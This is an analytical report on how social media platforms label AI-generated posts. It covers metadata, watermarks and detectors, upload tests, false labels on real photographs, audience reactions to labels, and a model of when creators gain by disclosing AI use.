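A platform that reads the record on upload can add a label without asking the creator, but toolmakers write the information in different ways. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, from IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, describes the situation in March 2026. OpenAI and Google used C2PA records, while Meta's image generator used a simpler tag developed by IPTC. LinkedIn seemed to read only C2PA records, and Instagram seemed to read only the tag. Pinterest read both, but it couldn't process the more complex version of C2PA that Google used. A picture from Meta's generator could therefore get a label on Instagram but not on LinkedIn, even if nobody had tampered with it. IPTC recommends that toolmakers write both.

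Platforms also destroy the records. *Drowning in AI Slop* describes a test in which AI-made files were uploaded to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and, where possible, downloaded again. Most of the metadata was gone. Someone who saves a clip from one of these platforms and posts it on another will usually pass on a file with no record, even if she isn't trying to hide anything. TikTok was the exception because it consistently wrote its own AI labels into downloaded files.

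### Watermarks

A hidden watermark is part of the picture or sound itself. An image generator can add one by changing many pixel values very slightly, in a pattern that people can't see but matching software can detect. Copies of the picture keep the pattern even if the metadata is lost. In the same download test, the signals that OpenAI's and Google's checking tools look for mostly survived the platforms' processing.

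Many files don't have a watermark. Only 4 of the 17 files in that test had SynthID, Google's hidden watermark. A platform also needs the right software for each type of watermark, and an operator who wants to avoid watermarks can choose a generator that doesn't add any.

Viewers can check visible watermarks without software, but they have to notice them and know what they mean. *Drowning in AI Slop* found visible AI marks on 31 of 141 posts produced by AI or 3D software. On 14 of the 31, the only mark was a small symbol for Gemini, Google's AI model, in the bottom right corner. 25 of the 31 also had a platform label or mentioned AI in the caption, so the mark was the only notice on six posts.

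### AI detectors

A detector learns from many examples how AI-made and human work tend to differ, then scores each new post. The platform labels posts that score above a threshold as AI-made. Lowering the threshold finds more AI posts but also mislabels more human ones.

Detectors are the only way to identify an AI post when the creator doesn't disclose it and the file has no metadata or watermark. YouTube began using one in May 2026. If a creator doesn't answer the question about AI and the detector finds significant photorealistic AI use, YouTube adds a label. *Drowning in AI Slop* found that labels were much more common on YouTube Shorts uploaded after June 2026 than on earlier ones, possibly because of the detector.

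Instagram may also be analysing the content of posts, although Meta names only its own AI tools and industry-standard signals as its detection methods. Two of the test files came from Luma, a generator that added a visible watermark but no machine-readable signal. Instagram labelled the Luma picture and YouTube labelled the Luma video. Either platform may have recognised the watermark rather than anything else in the content.

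### Which test uploads got a label?

The upload test took place on 21 September 2026. The researchers asked ten popular AI tools for a hyperrealistic person walking down a street and got nine pictures and eight videos. They posted these from an empty account and checked for labels after 24 hours. They posted only the videos to YouTube.

| Platform | Test uploads labelled | Files without a label |
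|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 (82%) | Kling picture and video; Luma video |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 (63%) | Grok, Kling and OpenAI videos |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 (59%) | OpenAI and Luma pictures and videos; Adobe, Kling and Runway pictures |
| X | 7 of 17 (41%) | Everything from Adobe, CapCut, HappyHorse, Kling, Luma and Meta |
| All four | 36 of 59 (61%) | |

Excluding Luma's files, which had no machine-readable signal, the platforms labelled 34 of 52 uploads, or 65%. Some of the failures are hard to explain. TikTok says it reads C2PA metadata, but it missed both of OpenAI's files, which contained it. Kling and HappyHorse wrote the same kind of tag into their videos, yet Instagram and YouTube labelled only HappyHorse's. Only Google's files got a label on every platform.

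The test used only one or two files per tool and a single account, so it can't show how reliable each platform is in general. The files also came straight from the generator, which made them close to the easiest case for a platform to detect. Editing a clip in another program first, or taking it from another platform, may well remove the signals, so the labelling rate for such posts is probably lower than 61%.

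### Labels on deepfakes in search results

The same researchers also checked the labels on the 10,722 posts they had collected from the four platforms in late August. Fifteen of their 20 search terms were about subjects where fakes can harm the public, such as "war", "migrants" and "storm", and the other five were about AI itself.

At least two researchers judged each post in the random sample of 500. They counted 75 deepfakes, using the European Commission's reading of the legal definition. Of these, 43 were among the 400 posts from the risky search terms, and only 14 of the 43 (33%) had a platform's AI label. The deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views but an average of 8 million, because a few had far more views than the rest.

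Labels were more common under the AI search terms, probably because someone who tags a clip "madewithai" has little interest in passing it off as real. This raised the overall share of posts with a label or visible mark to 58% of those made with AI or 3D software. The 33% found under the other search terms is more relevant to someone trying to judge whether a clip of a missile strike is real.

Labels were also distributed very unevenly across the full set of posts:

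| Platform | Posts with an AI label, risky terms | Posts with an AI label, AI terms | Labels visible without opening the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 19% | 74% | 60% |
| TikTok | 11% | 50% | 100% |
| YouTube | 5% | 33% | 82% |
| X | 1% | 18% | 100% |

These percentages don't measure accuracy, because nobody knows how many of the 10,722 posts were AI-made. Instagram might label AI posts more reliably than X, or it might have more of them.

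The 33% is also imprecise. It comes from only 43 deepfakes, about eleven per platform, so chance alone could easily move it anywhere between about 20% and 48%. The labelling rate for AI posts and deepfakes under the risky terms ranged from 20% to 50% across the four platforms, but there is too little data to rank them.

The figure could also be biased because the researchers called a post AI-made only if they saw clear signs of it, so they may have missed the best fakes. They also couldn't count deepfakes that the platforms had already removed. Pairs of researchers agreed on whether a post was a deepfake only 84% of the time before discussing their disagreements. The results come from before Meta's December rules, and X didn't require creators to label anything, so missing labels there didn't necessarily break a rule.

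The platforms' own reports aren't enough to establish how often the labels are right. The EU has a public database of moderation decisions, but users can't filter it for AI labels on these platforms.

### Are the labels getting better?

Many AI posts probably go unlabelled, although no two audits used the same method. In June 2025, Stanusch and colleagues found that about half of the AI posts in TikTok's top search results had some disclosure. Instagram had labelled 3 of 13 AI posts. Instagram's labels didn't appear on its website at the time, but they did by August 2026.

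Indicator, a publication about digital deception, ran the first large upload test in the autumn of 2025. It published 516 AI-made posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Google and Meta often failed to label material from their own generators. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a repeat of the test in March 2026, with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest had the highest labelling rate, at 67%. YouTube labelled about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105 images.

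Instagram was therefore the worst of the five platforms in March and the best of the four in September. Part of the rise from 14% to 82% could come from the choice of tools or from how the testers uploaded the files, since Indicator found that even the type of device affected whether a post got a label. But the rise is very large, and Instagram had most likely started to read C2PA records, since it apparently ignored them in March and labelled every file that had one in September.

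TikTok also now seems to add far more of the official labels itself. Creators had added about 96% of the official labels among the automated accounts of 2025 and 37% in the 2026 search results, although these are different samples.

The accuracy of TikTok's system in 2025 is less clear. Stanusch and colleagues found 293 AI posts with a hidden marker that, in their reading, meant the system had judged them not to be AI-made. They put the system's accuracy at 95%, but their counts don't obviously support this. TikTok had labelled 347 posts correctly, so if their reading of the marker is right, the system was wrong on nearly half of the posts where its verdict could be seen.

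Viewers usually don't point out AI posts in the comments. Of the automated accounts' posts that had comments, only 16.5% had one among the first 50 that mentioned AI or questioned whether the post was real. Such comments were more common when the creator had disclosed the use of AI, so some of them probably just repeated the label.

### Why an accurate detector can produce many false labels

The share of AI labels that are wrong depends on both the detector's accuracy and the share of posts that are AI-made. The table shows how a hypothetical detector that catches 90% of AI posts and wrongly flags 1% of human posts would label 10,000 posts.

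| | 20% of posts are AI-made | 2% of posts are AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| AI posts | 2,000 | 200 |
| AI posts with a label | 1,800 | 180 |
| Human posts | 8,000 | 9,800 |
| Human posts with a label | 80 | 98 |
| Share of labels that are false | 4% | 35% |

The detector is equally good in both cases, but when AI posts are rare, it has few to label correctly and still wrongly flags some human posts, so a larger share of its labels are false. If *a* is the share of posts that are AI-made, *c* the share of AI posts that the detector catches and *f* the share of human posts that it wrongly flags, the share of labels that are false is *f*(1 − *a*) / (*f*(1 − *a*) + *ca*).

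To cut the share of flags that are wrong to about 5% when 2% of posts are AI-made, the detector could wrongly flag no more than one human post in a thousand. The platform could get closer to that rate by raising the detector's threshold, but it would then miss more AI posts. A detector that works well on a feed full of AI videos can therefore be a bad choice for, say, a photography forum where almost everyone uses a camera.

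Real detectors can be worse than this example. The detector that Wu and colleagues ran on LinkedIn posts wrongly flagged 6.6% of human writing from before ChatGPT. If that rate still holds, people wrote up to 24% of the recent posts it flagged.

Even a low error rate can eventually affect most creators. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human posts at random, a photographer who posts 200 real pictures a year has an 87% chance of getting at least one false label in that time. In practice, errors are spread unevenly, so a photographer whose polished style resembles AI output may get false labels repeatedly, while many others will never get one.

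*Drowning in AI Slop* gives a rough idea of how common false labels are on the big platforms. Among the 500 posts, five had a platform's AI label although the researchers had found no clear sign of AI. Some of these may have been AI posts that the researchers didn't recognize. Around 80 of the sample's AI posts had a label or a visible mark, so false labels probably made up no more than 6 or 7% of all posts with a label or mark. The share could be higher in an ordinary feed, because the search terms had filled the sample with AI posts.

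### Real photographs with an AI label

The best-documented false labels came from metadata, which the software had often read correctly. In May 2024, the photographer Peter Yan publicly asked Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, why Yan's photo of Mount Fuji had a "Made with AI" label. Yan had removed a rubbish bin with a generative tool in Photoshop, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled ‘Made With AI’ When They’re Not* (2024). AI had been involved, but most people would take the label to mean that the mountain was fake.

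PetaPixel, a photography news site, tested Instagram's AI label by removing a tiny speck from a photograph of a building. Instagram labelled the picture when PetaPixel used Photoshop's Generative Fill, but not when it used three older Photoshop tools, although the results looked the same. PetaPixel also found that it could avoid the label by copying the edited picture into a blank document and saving it again. Anyone who wanted to deceive people could do the same with an entirely AI-generated picture.

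Some creators couldn't tell why their posts had been labeled. Julien Cadot, a professional inline skater, told PetaPixel he didn't know why Instagram had labeled his video. The former White House photographer Pete Souza found a label on a picture of a basketball game, taken on film 40 years earlier. He suspected Adobe's cropping tool had caused it, according to a copy of a Verge article on thevergetoday.pages.dev.

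Meta's switch to the wording "AI info" in July 2024 didn't change which kinds of pictures got a label, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024). In late summer 2026, users were still complaining that removing a background in the design program Canva could trigger the label, while some AI-generated pictures had none, according to gen-ai.news' *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026).

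The site argues that these two kinds of error leave Instagram worse off than if it had no labels. That seems too strong, because Instagram labelled 14 of 17 test files in the same month and false labels look fairly rare. But even rare errors affect many people at this scale. If only 1% of the 330 million labelled items that Meta counted on Instagram in October 2024 were falsely labelled, that would be more than 3 million errors.

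### What a false label costs

The false labels wasted Yan's and Cadot's time and cast doubt on their honesty, in Yan's case over a picture he had travelled to take. Neither is known to have lost followers or income. Yan's label had disappeared by the time PetaPixel published its article, but he had received a reply from the head of Instagram, which most photographers can't count on.

Detection errors matter more now that Meta demotes realistic AI posts without a label, and Hutchinson warns that the new enforcement could produce more mistakes. If Instagram mistakes a real photograph for AI, the photographer can ask for a review or add a false AI label. The label may well restore her audience sooner, but a wildlife photographer who sells prints would find it hard to accept.

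Other people can also accuse a creator of using AI, and a platform's appeal process doesn't help against a suspicious comment. Such suspicions are unreliable. In the Thanksgiving experiment, 61% of the students in threads without any AI believed one was taking part. According to Indicator, better labels alone won't stop people from dismissing real pictures as AI-made. Writers have particular trouble defending themselves, because pasted text has no metadata that could clear them.

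### How can people show that their work is human-made?

An appeal is the most obvious remedy for a false label. A successful appeal shows that a reviewer changed the platform's decision, but it doesn't prove the label was wrong, because the reviewer may have had no more information than the detector used. Appeals work best when the creator can send in new evidence, such as the original camera file.

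A creator who thinks YouTube's detector has wrongly identified a video as AI-generated can change the disclosure in the account settings, apparently without having to prove anything. A dishonest creator can do the same, so a label that creators can remove is only as reliable as self-disclosure. Automatic detection is still an improvement on waiting for creators to volunteer the information, because a dishonest creator now has to make a false statement rather than just leave a box empty.

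Creators can't remove YouTube's AI label if they made the video with YouTube's own AI tools or if its C2PA metadata indicates that it is fully AI-generated. This rule seems sensible because such evidence is much stronger than a detector's score. YouTube says the label by itself doesn't affect recommendations or earnings, so a false label should do less damage than a mistaken demotion on Instagram.

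Instagram's "Captured with a camera" label instead offers positive evidence that a picture came from a camera. Tom's Guide's *Instagram says AI killed the curated feed* reports Mosseri's suggestion that camera makers go further and have the camera sign each picture as it takes it. The signature would work much like the one on an AI tool's record, but the secret key would be inside the camera. A valid signature could show which device took the picture, when and where, and that nobody had secretly changed it since.

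It couldn't show that the scene was real, because someone can point a camera at a screen showing an AI-generated picture, or photograph actors in a staged riot. It also doesn't help with much honest work. Souza's film photograph is decades older than any such system, and an illustrator who draws on a tablet has no camera file to show.

Process records cover more kinds of work. An illustrator can keep sketches and layered files, a musician can keep the separate recordings of each instrument, and a novelist can keep drafts with their editing history. The harder a record is to fake, the stronger the evidence it provides. A twenty-hour video of someone's hands painting is strong evidence of how that painting was made, while five rough drafts of an essay are weak evidence because a chatbot can write them in a minute. A long editing history is better, although someone could fake one by retyping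 an AI text over several evenings and adding a few false starts.

A creator's records are more convincing if the creator shared them with an editor or stored them with an independent service before anyone complained, rather than producing them after an accusation. Keeping these records takes time and sharing them can expose private notes or unfinished ideas, and most of this burden falls on people who have done nothing wrong.

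A human-made certificate saves the audience from having to examine a creator's process records. An organisation lets the creator display its mark on a book, song or picture, and the audience relies on the organisation's judgement. The mark can't prove more than the check behind it. If the creator only signs a declaration, the mark proves only that she made a promise, though the organisation then has grounds to withdraw the mark if she lied. If the organisation examines process records, the mark is about as reliable as those records.

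Random checks could make declarations more reliable at a modest cost. If an organisation thoroughly examines a random one in twenty works, someone who falsely certifies 20 works has a 64% chance of having at least one examined. That won't deter someone who can return under a new name, as many automated accounts do, but it might deter an author with a reputation to lose.

Every certificate also needs a definition of "human-made". Forbidding all AI would exclude a novelist who uses it to check her spelling, as well as Yan's picture of Mount Fuji. If certifiers allow minor help, they have to decide what counts as minor, a question that also caused problems for Meta's first label.

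## How do audiences respond to AI work and to its labels?

People often like AI work when they don't know where it came from, and like it less once they believe AI made it. A study of unlabelled posts and a study of labels can therefore reach opposite conclusions and both be right.

### AI writing without a label

The LinkedIn study by Wu and colleagues is the largest test of how people respond to unlabelled AI writing. Its detector gave each post an AI score between 0 (human-written) and 1 (AI-generated). The researchers compared each post with the same author's other posts, because people with big followings get more likes whatever they write. They could do this for 106,968 of the 420,288 authors, who had written 559,149 posts.

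A post that scored 0.1 higher than its author's others got 1.5% more engagement (reactions plus comments), which compounds to about 16% across the whole scale. Few posts differ by that much, though. A typical difference in score was 0.13, which corresponds to 2% more engagement. For the median post, which had 66 reactions and 5 comments, that is an extra reaction or two.

Ten features of the posts, mainly length and links, accounted for 92% of the association between AI scores and engagement. Posts with higher AI scores were longer, and a post twice as long as the author's others got 24% more engagement. They also contained fewer links, and posts with a link got 17% less engagement. Posts that asked readers to respond, such as one that told them to comment "TRUST" to receive a money-making tip, got about 60% more comments. Only 3% of posts did this, so it explains little of the overall result.

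These findings don't prove that AI caused the extra engagement. An author announcing a new business may write more than usual, leave out the link and have a chatbot polish the text because she cares about the post. It might have done just as well without the chatbot. The 92% figure doesn't show whether AI raised engagement by making posts longer or whether authors' reasons for writing led them both to write more and to use AI.

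Authors whose AI scores rose got 5.6% more engagement per post in the second half of their posting history, and those whose scores fell got 6.4% less. This still doesn't show that AI use caused the changes, because an author who becomes more ambitious might use more AI and also try harder in other ways.

Another problem is that the detector gave LinkedIn posts from before ChatGPT an average score of 0.39, compared with 0.50 for recent ones, so much of the score reflects a style that people also use without AI. Readers may be rewarding polished posts whether or not AI was involved.

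Engagement is also an imperfect measure of enjoyment. Authors who relied heavily on AI got fewer reactions than others but many more comments, after adjusting for follower counts, which were often missing. They asked for comments more often, which may partly explain why they got more, and software may have written some of the comments.

### Pictures that people take for human work

In the autumn of 2024, the blog Astral Codex Ten showed its readers 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and asked which ones a person had made and which one they liked best. Chen, Zhu and Zheng analysed the answers of 11,123 people in *Beauty Is Human* (2026). The median respondent classified 60% of the pictures correctly, and the two most popular pictures were AI-generated.

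Respondents with the lowest opinion of AI art chose an AI-generated picture as their favourite 47% of the time, compared with 60% for those with the highest opinion and 52% if they had picked at random. A low opinion of AI art therefore had only a small effect on which picture respondents liked best. In every opinion group, 34% to 41% of people chose an AI-generated favourite and believed a human had made it.

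People also tended to think that humans had made the pictures they liked. Respondents judged their own favourite to be human-made 77% of the time, compared with 55% when other respondents judged the same pictures. This pattern held for all 50 pictures.

People may enjoy a picture more because they think a person made it, or they may infer from how much a picture moves them that a person made it. Respondents named their favourite after judging all the pictures, so the first explanation is possible. But Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in an older experiment in which 230 people rated poems before guessing who wrote them. Each extra point on a seven-point scale was associated with a chance of crediting a human that was 11.5 percentage points higher. This doesn't prove the second explanation, because readers can suspect that a chatbot wrote a poem before they rate it.

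The picture test compared good human art with good AI art. The human works were well regarded, and people who make AI art had submitted the AI ones. The participants were also readers of a single blog, which makes them an unusual audience. The results show that people who dislike AI art in general can still love a particular AI picture, but are weak evidence of how audiences respond to low-effort clips in a feed.

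### What happens when a post has an AI label?

In *Made with AI*, Carney, Riveros and Tully (2026) found that disclosing AI use reduced engagement, both on TikTok after it introduced its disclosure policy and in eight preregistered experiments. According to Science Says' *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*, the TikTok data covered 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, and posts that people knew were made with AI got 7 to 8% fewer likes.

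The TikTok data alone would be weak evidence, because creators mostly decide what to label. Perhaps they label the clips they made in a hurry, which would have done badly even without a label. The experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide who sees a label.

Carney and colleagues attribute the drop in engagement to a weaker parasocial connection, the one-sided bond that viewers feel with creators they have never met. They found that worries about quality and a general aversion to AI didn't explain the drop. According to figures from Science Says, people thought that creators who used AI had put in 15.6% less effort, and felt 14.5% less connected to them. The drop disappeared when the AI tool seemed to take skill and effort to use, as with some of Photoshop's filters.

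A second pair of experiments found much larger effects. Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer (2026), in *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media*, showed Instagram profiles to 325 people in one experiment and 371 in the other. A label described the pictures as human-created, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. Sørensen, in *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, reports how far emotional engagement fell compared with the human-created label:

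| Type of content | "AI-enhanced" | "AI-generated" |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional, such as a travel influencer's sunset | About 24 points lower | About 46 points lower |
| Rational, such as an explanation of a product feature | About 13 points lower | About 27 points lower |

The second experiment tested whether disclosing the use of AI later reduces the penalty. When participants learned that AI had enhanced emotional content only after seeing it, the penalty shrank by about 13 points. The delay made no difference for fully AI-generated content. Michael Wessel, one of the researchers, suggests that people may feel deceived when they find out afterwards that there was no human creator.

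Other studies found no drop in engagement. In a sample of TikTok search results from June 2025, Stanusch and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI videos. Viewers shared AI videos, labelled or not, about 1.15 times as often as other videos. *Labeling Synthetic Content* describes an experiment in which 911 people saw one of ten label designs or none. The labels made people more likely to think that AI was involved but, according to a later review by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, didn't change how much they engaged. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) tested 105 people and found that longer labels seemed more transparent but didn't affect engagement.

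Lau's *This Video Was Made by AI* describes a study of short videos in which disclosure instead raised engagement, although it lowered people's opinion of the videos' quality. Curiosity might explain this, since viewers may watch to the end or comment because they are looking for the AI's mistakes.

### Why do the results differ?

The TikTok search sample was too small to detect an effect like the 7% drop that Carney and colleagues found. It contained 140 AI videos, roughly half of them labelled. Likes on short videos vary widely, and if they typically vary by a factor of about seven in either direction, a comparison of two groups of 70 videos can only detect a difference when one group gets roughly twice as many likes as the other, or more. The videos were also among the top search results, so the sample probably missed any that did poorly because of a label.

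Another possible reason is that automated AI accounts had posted 86% of those videos. If a label reduces engagement by weakening viewers' bond with a creator, it should do less harm to videos from accounts that nobody feels close to. This would explain both findings, and it would mean that labels do the most harm to creators whose followers care about them personally.

Seeger and colleagues compared AI labels with a label that described the pictures as human-created. Part of the 46-point gap may therefore come from the reassurance of the human-created label, which ordinary posts don't have.

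Finally, a label can't affect people who don't see it. Participants in an experiment look at a few posts and have little else to do, whereas people on a real feed scroll past a label in a second or two. Wessel told Sørensen that many platforms deliberately make their labels easy to overlook, to meet transparency rules without losing engagement. That motive is hard to verify, but a notice in a menu or at the end of a long description is easy to miss.

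### Do labels make people trust the creator less?

People who disclose their AI use usually lose trust. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which this happened whether the disclosure was voluntary or required. This seems unfair to honest creators, because someone who hides the same AI use keeps her audience's trust as long as nobody finds out.

More detailed disclosure doesn't necessarily increase trust. LeeYouk also cites research in which detailed disclosures on news stories led people to check sources more often but lowered their trust and willingness to subscribe, even though they had said they preferred detail. LeeYouk then presents a feed where creators could record which parts of a picture AI had changed and why. Fifteen viewers who used it to judge pictures about a war consulted these records, but approving of a creator's disclosure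 didn't consistently lead them to trust what the picture showed. This is sensible, since a full account of how someone made a picture of an explosion doesn't show that the explosion happened.

Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?* cites a 2025 Ipsos survey in which 79% of respondents across 30 countries agreed that companies should have to disclose their use of AI. This is consistent with people liking a post less once it is labelled, because they use the information they asked for when they judge the post.

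### True claims with AI pictures

A label describes how a picture was made, but readers also use it to judge whether the accompanying claim is true. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) showed this in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, an experiment with 1,354 people in the EU and the United States. Participants judged true and false claims in news-like posts, and both kinds appeared with human-made and AI-generated pictures. One group saw no labels, a second saw correct labels on all the AI pictures, and a third saw labels that were sometimes wrong.

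People correctly rejected false claims with AI pictures 84.9% of the time when the picture had a label and 82.1% of the time when it didn't. But labels also made people less likely to believe true claims with AI pictures, reducing the odds by about a fifth in the study's statistical model. This effect was almost exactly as large as the benefit for false claims.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labels made people worse at telling true claims from false ones, although the change was tiny and only just statistically significant. People seem to have treated "AI-generated" as meaning "false". The researchers had hoped that labels might make people think harder about whether a post was true, which would have made them better at telling the difference.

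I think this shortcut is more reasonable than the experiment makes it look. The researchers had arranged for half of the claims with AI pictures to be true, so the label didn't indicate whether a claim was true. They had to write the true captions themselves because they couldn't find enough suitable posts on fact-checking sites. Most news organisations don't yet illustrate their stories with realistic AI pictures, so a label on what looks like a news photo may be a fair reason for doubt. The shortcut will become less reliable if honest publishers use such pictures more.

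*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested an AI label on an article with a representative sample of British adults, whereas much of the earlier research had used volunteers from online panels. People who saw the label thought the article was less accurate, but the label's other effects were limited.

### Do unlabelled posts gain belief they haven't earned?

If a platform labels some AI posts, people may assume that the others are real. Researchers had already found this "implied truth effect" with fact-checking labels, where warnings on some false headlines made the unlabeled ones more believable.

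In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) showed 877 people in Germany twelve Instagram-style posts, six of which contained AI-generated or AI-altered pictures, and asked whether the events had really happened. Labels lowered belief in the labelled pictures by a modest amount, about 0.27 standard deviations. The drop was similar whether the label read "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Belief in unlabelled pictures rose by about a fifth as much, a small implied authenticity effect.

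Such belief is harmless if the unlabelled picture is real, but platforms miss many fakes. *Drowning in AI Slop* found platform labels on only a third of the deepfakes in its searches on risky subjects. If an unlabelled fake gains as much belief as the unlabelled pictures did in the German experiment, each labelled fake loses 0.27 and each unlabelled one gains about 0.05. Labels would then reduce average belief in fakes as long as the platform labels more than one in six, so at one in three they would do more good than harm overall. This calculation is rough because labels were far more common in the experiment than in most feeds, and the spillover may depend on how many labels people see. Even if average belief falls, people who come across the unlabelled fakes are slightly easier to fool than before.

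AI labels may also make people more likely to believe false claims that come with human-made pictures. In the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, seeing AI labels lowered the odds that people would reject such a claim by roughly a seventh. An AI label can't help when a real photograph of one riot is passed off as another, and readers who have learned to look for labels may stop looking for other signs that a claim is false.

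### How do people judge AI personas?

Much less is known about AI personas than about human creators who use AI. Science Says warns that the 7 to 8% drop in likes may not apply to AI influencers, whose audience expects AI. Viewers of a human creator, by contrast, learn something unwelcome from the label about a person they thought they knew.

Openly artificial personas can attract viewers. In the AI Forensics study of automated TikTok accounts, one whose name made its artificiality fairly plain, aigirlfriendsjp, published 141 posts in a month, with an average of 58,712 views. But views are a poor measure of trust, because someone who watches a clip of an attractive woman without caring whether she exists may still not want her advice on face cream.

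An AI persona can also disappoint an audience that wants to see real people. Science Says reports that when the fashion magazine SheerLux introduced its AI avatars in a video, the post got about half of the magazine's usual engagement and mixed comments. This was one post about a controversial change, so it can't show how the avatars would have done once readers were used to them.

Where an AI character appears may affect trust as much as the character itself. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, who presented the same human-written Airbnb profiles as the work of either people or AI. Hosts with supposedly AI-written profiles lost trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mix of human-written and AI-written profiles. The researchers call this the Replicant Effect. If it extends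 to personas, an AI character would lose more trust on Instagram, surrounded by real people, than on an AI-only platform like Vibes. Nobody seems to have tested this directly, and an Airbnb host, unlike an AI character, is a real person.

### What do people mean by "slop"?

People don't apply the word "slop" to everything AI makes. Li and Banks studied 516 posts and comments from six Reddit forums that contained the phrase "AI slop" and dated from January 2023 to October 2025. They used these discussions to define slop as "audience-contested AI-generated content characterized by constitutional defects and enabled by platform logics".

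"Constitutional defects" are faults in the content itself. Some are visual, such as animals with human fingers or an exit sign that reads "expror". Others are in the story, such as a character who becomes rich between two shots without explanation or a death that turns out to be temporary. Users also complained about invented facts, including false reports that celebrities had died.

Many of the complaints were moral. People asked why so many AI videos showed animals being hurt, why the cat characters were sexualised, and why the black cat was always the villain. Better video models will fix errors such as malformed fingers but not these problems, because operators choose cruelty and sex to attract attention.

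The rest of the definition covers how slop spreads and how people argue about it. Users blamed recommendation systems for pushing these videos at them. Some resisted, and some defended good AI work against the label of slop. Others admitted that they found the videos entertaining, so view counts can include people who call the videos slop.

The sample came mostly from forums where people go to complain, and every post in it already used the insult, so the study can't show how common the attitude is. The only broad figure is from a June 2026 Gartner survey, cited by Wu and colleagues, in which 49% of US consumers said generative AI had made content worse.

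An AI label doesn't reliably identify slop in this sense, because it would appear both on a careful animated film that took someone three months and on a clip of a kitten in a blender. Viewers who use the label to avoid clips like that may also avoid the film.

### The same post, with and without a label

Viewers seem to respond more to where they believe a post came from than to where it actually came from. The clearest evidence is an experiment reported in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand* (Adena, Alabrese and colleagues, 2025). In it, 2,870 British adults were given the same news article about protests in California. The article had either the original press photo or a closely matched AI picture, with or without a label giving the picture's source. Participants could then sign up for the publisher's newsletter.

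Neither the picture nor the label made much difference to the average sign-up rate, which was between 36.5% and 39.3% in all four groups. But people who thought the picture was AI-generated were about 10 percentage points less likely to sign up, even if they had seen the real photo. Of those who saw the real photo without a credit, 47% said it was AI-generated, almost the same as the 46% who said so about the unlabelled AI picture.

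Adena and colleagues conclude that AI pictures raise demand when they go unnoticed. I don't think their comparison shows this. They compared people who mistook the AI picture for a real one with people who mistook the real photo for AI, so the result mostly measures the effect of the belief again. An unnoticed AI picture may do no better than a real photo that readers accept as real. The belief may not be the cause either. Someone who already distrusts the publisher might both refuse the newsletter and assume the picture is fake.

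If belief about who made a post does matter, though, a simple calculation can reconcile most of the findings. Suppose a human-made post would get 100 likes if every viewer thought a person had made it, and viewers who suspect AI are 40% less likely to like it. If 45% of viewers suspect AI, the post gets 82 likes. Now suppose an AI version is 5% more appealing and the same share of viewers suspect AI. Without a label, it gets 86 likes, more than the human post. A small label that only some people notice might raise the share who suspect AI to 60%. The AI version would then get 80 likes, fewer than the human post.

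The numbers in this example are made up, but they show how a label can lose AI work the audience it would otherwise gain, which gives a creator a reason not to disclose the use of AI. They also show how a large effect in an experiment can become a small one on TikTok. Believing that AI made the post cuts a viewer's chance of liking it by 40%, but the label reduces the post's likes by only 7% because most viewers either already suspected AI or never noticed the label.

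Even if nobody posts an AI version, the human creator's post in this example gets 82 likes instead of 100 because nearly half of her viewers wrongly suspect that she used AI.

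## When does a creator gain by disclosing AI use?

A creator may lose part of her audience if she labels AI work, but if she doesn't label it, she loses audience only if the platform detects it. If the label reduces a post's reach by a share *L* and detection reduces it by a share *P*, a creator who cares only about audience gains by disclosing when the chance of detection is greater than *L*/*P*, because her expected loss from not disclosing is then greater than *L*.

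Suppose a label reduces a post's reach by 20% and being caught without one reduces it by 70%. The creator then gains by disclosing if the platform catches more than about 29% of undisclosed AI posts. That threshold falls to 10% if the label reduces reach by only 7%, about the drop in likes that Carney and colleagues measured on TikTok, and rises to 66% if it reduces reach by 46%, the largest drop in Seeger and colleagues' experiments. Platforms labelled 61% of the files in the September 2026 upload test but only a third of the deepfakes in searches on risky subjects, so the same creator could gain by disclosing AI use in one post and hiding it in another.

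### A model of the choice

*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) extends this reasoning to a whole platform, where creators also decide whether to use AI. In its model, each creator makes one post. Human work costs *c* and has a quality of 1. AI work costs δ*c*, where δ is less than 1, and has a quality of *v*, which may be higher or lower than 1. Revenue rises with quality, and the platform keeps a share *r* of the revenue.

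Viewers discount AI work if they know about it. They credit a labelled post with only a fraction *f* of its quality, and *f* varies evenly between 0 and 1 across creators. A creator of playful animations might have a high *f* and a war photographer a low one. The platform detects AI with probability β. If it catches a creator who should have disclosed, viewers reduce the post's value by a further factor *k*, because she seems to have deceived them, and the platform imposes a penalty *p*. Her expected profit is:

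- (1 − *r*) − *c* for human work
- (1 − *r*)*fv* − δ*c* for AI work that she discloses
- (1 − *r*)[β(*fkv* − *p*) + (1 − β)*v*] − δ*c* for AI work that she hides

If the platform doesn't require disclosure, it labels the AI posts it detects, and there is no penalty or loss of trust.

This example uses the values behind the paper's charts: a 30% commission, 60% detection, *k* of 0.8 and a human production cost equal to half the post's revenue. It also assumes that AI work is as good as human work and costs half as much. If a human-made post brings in $100, its creator receives $70 after commission, spends $50 on production and makes a $20 profit.

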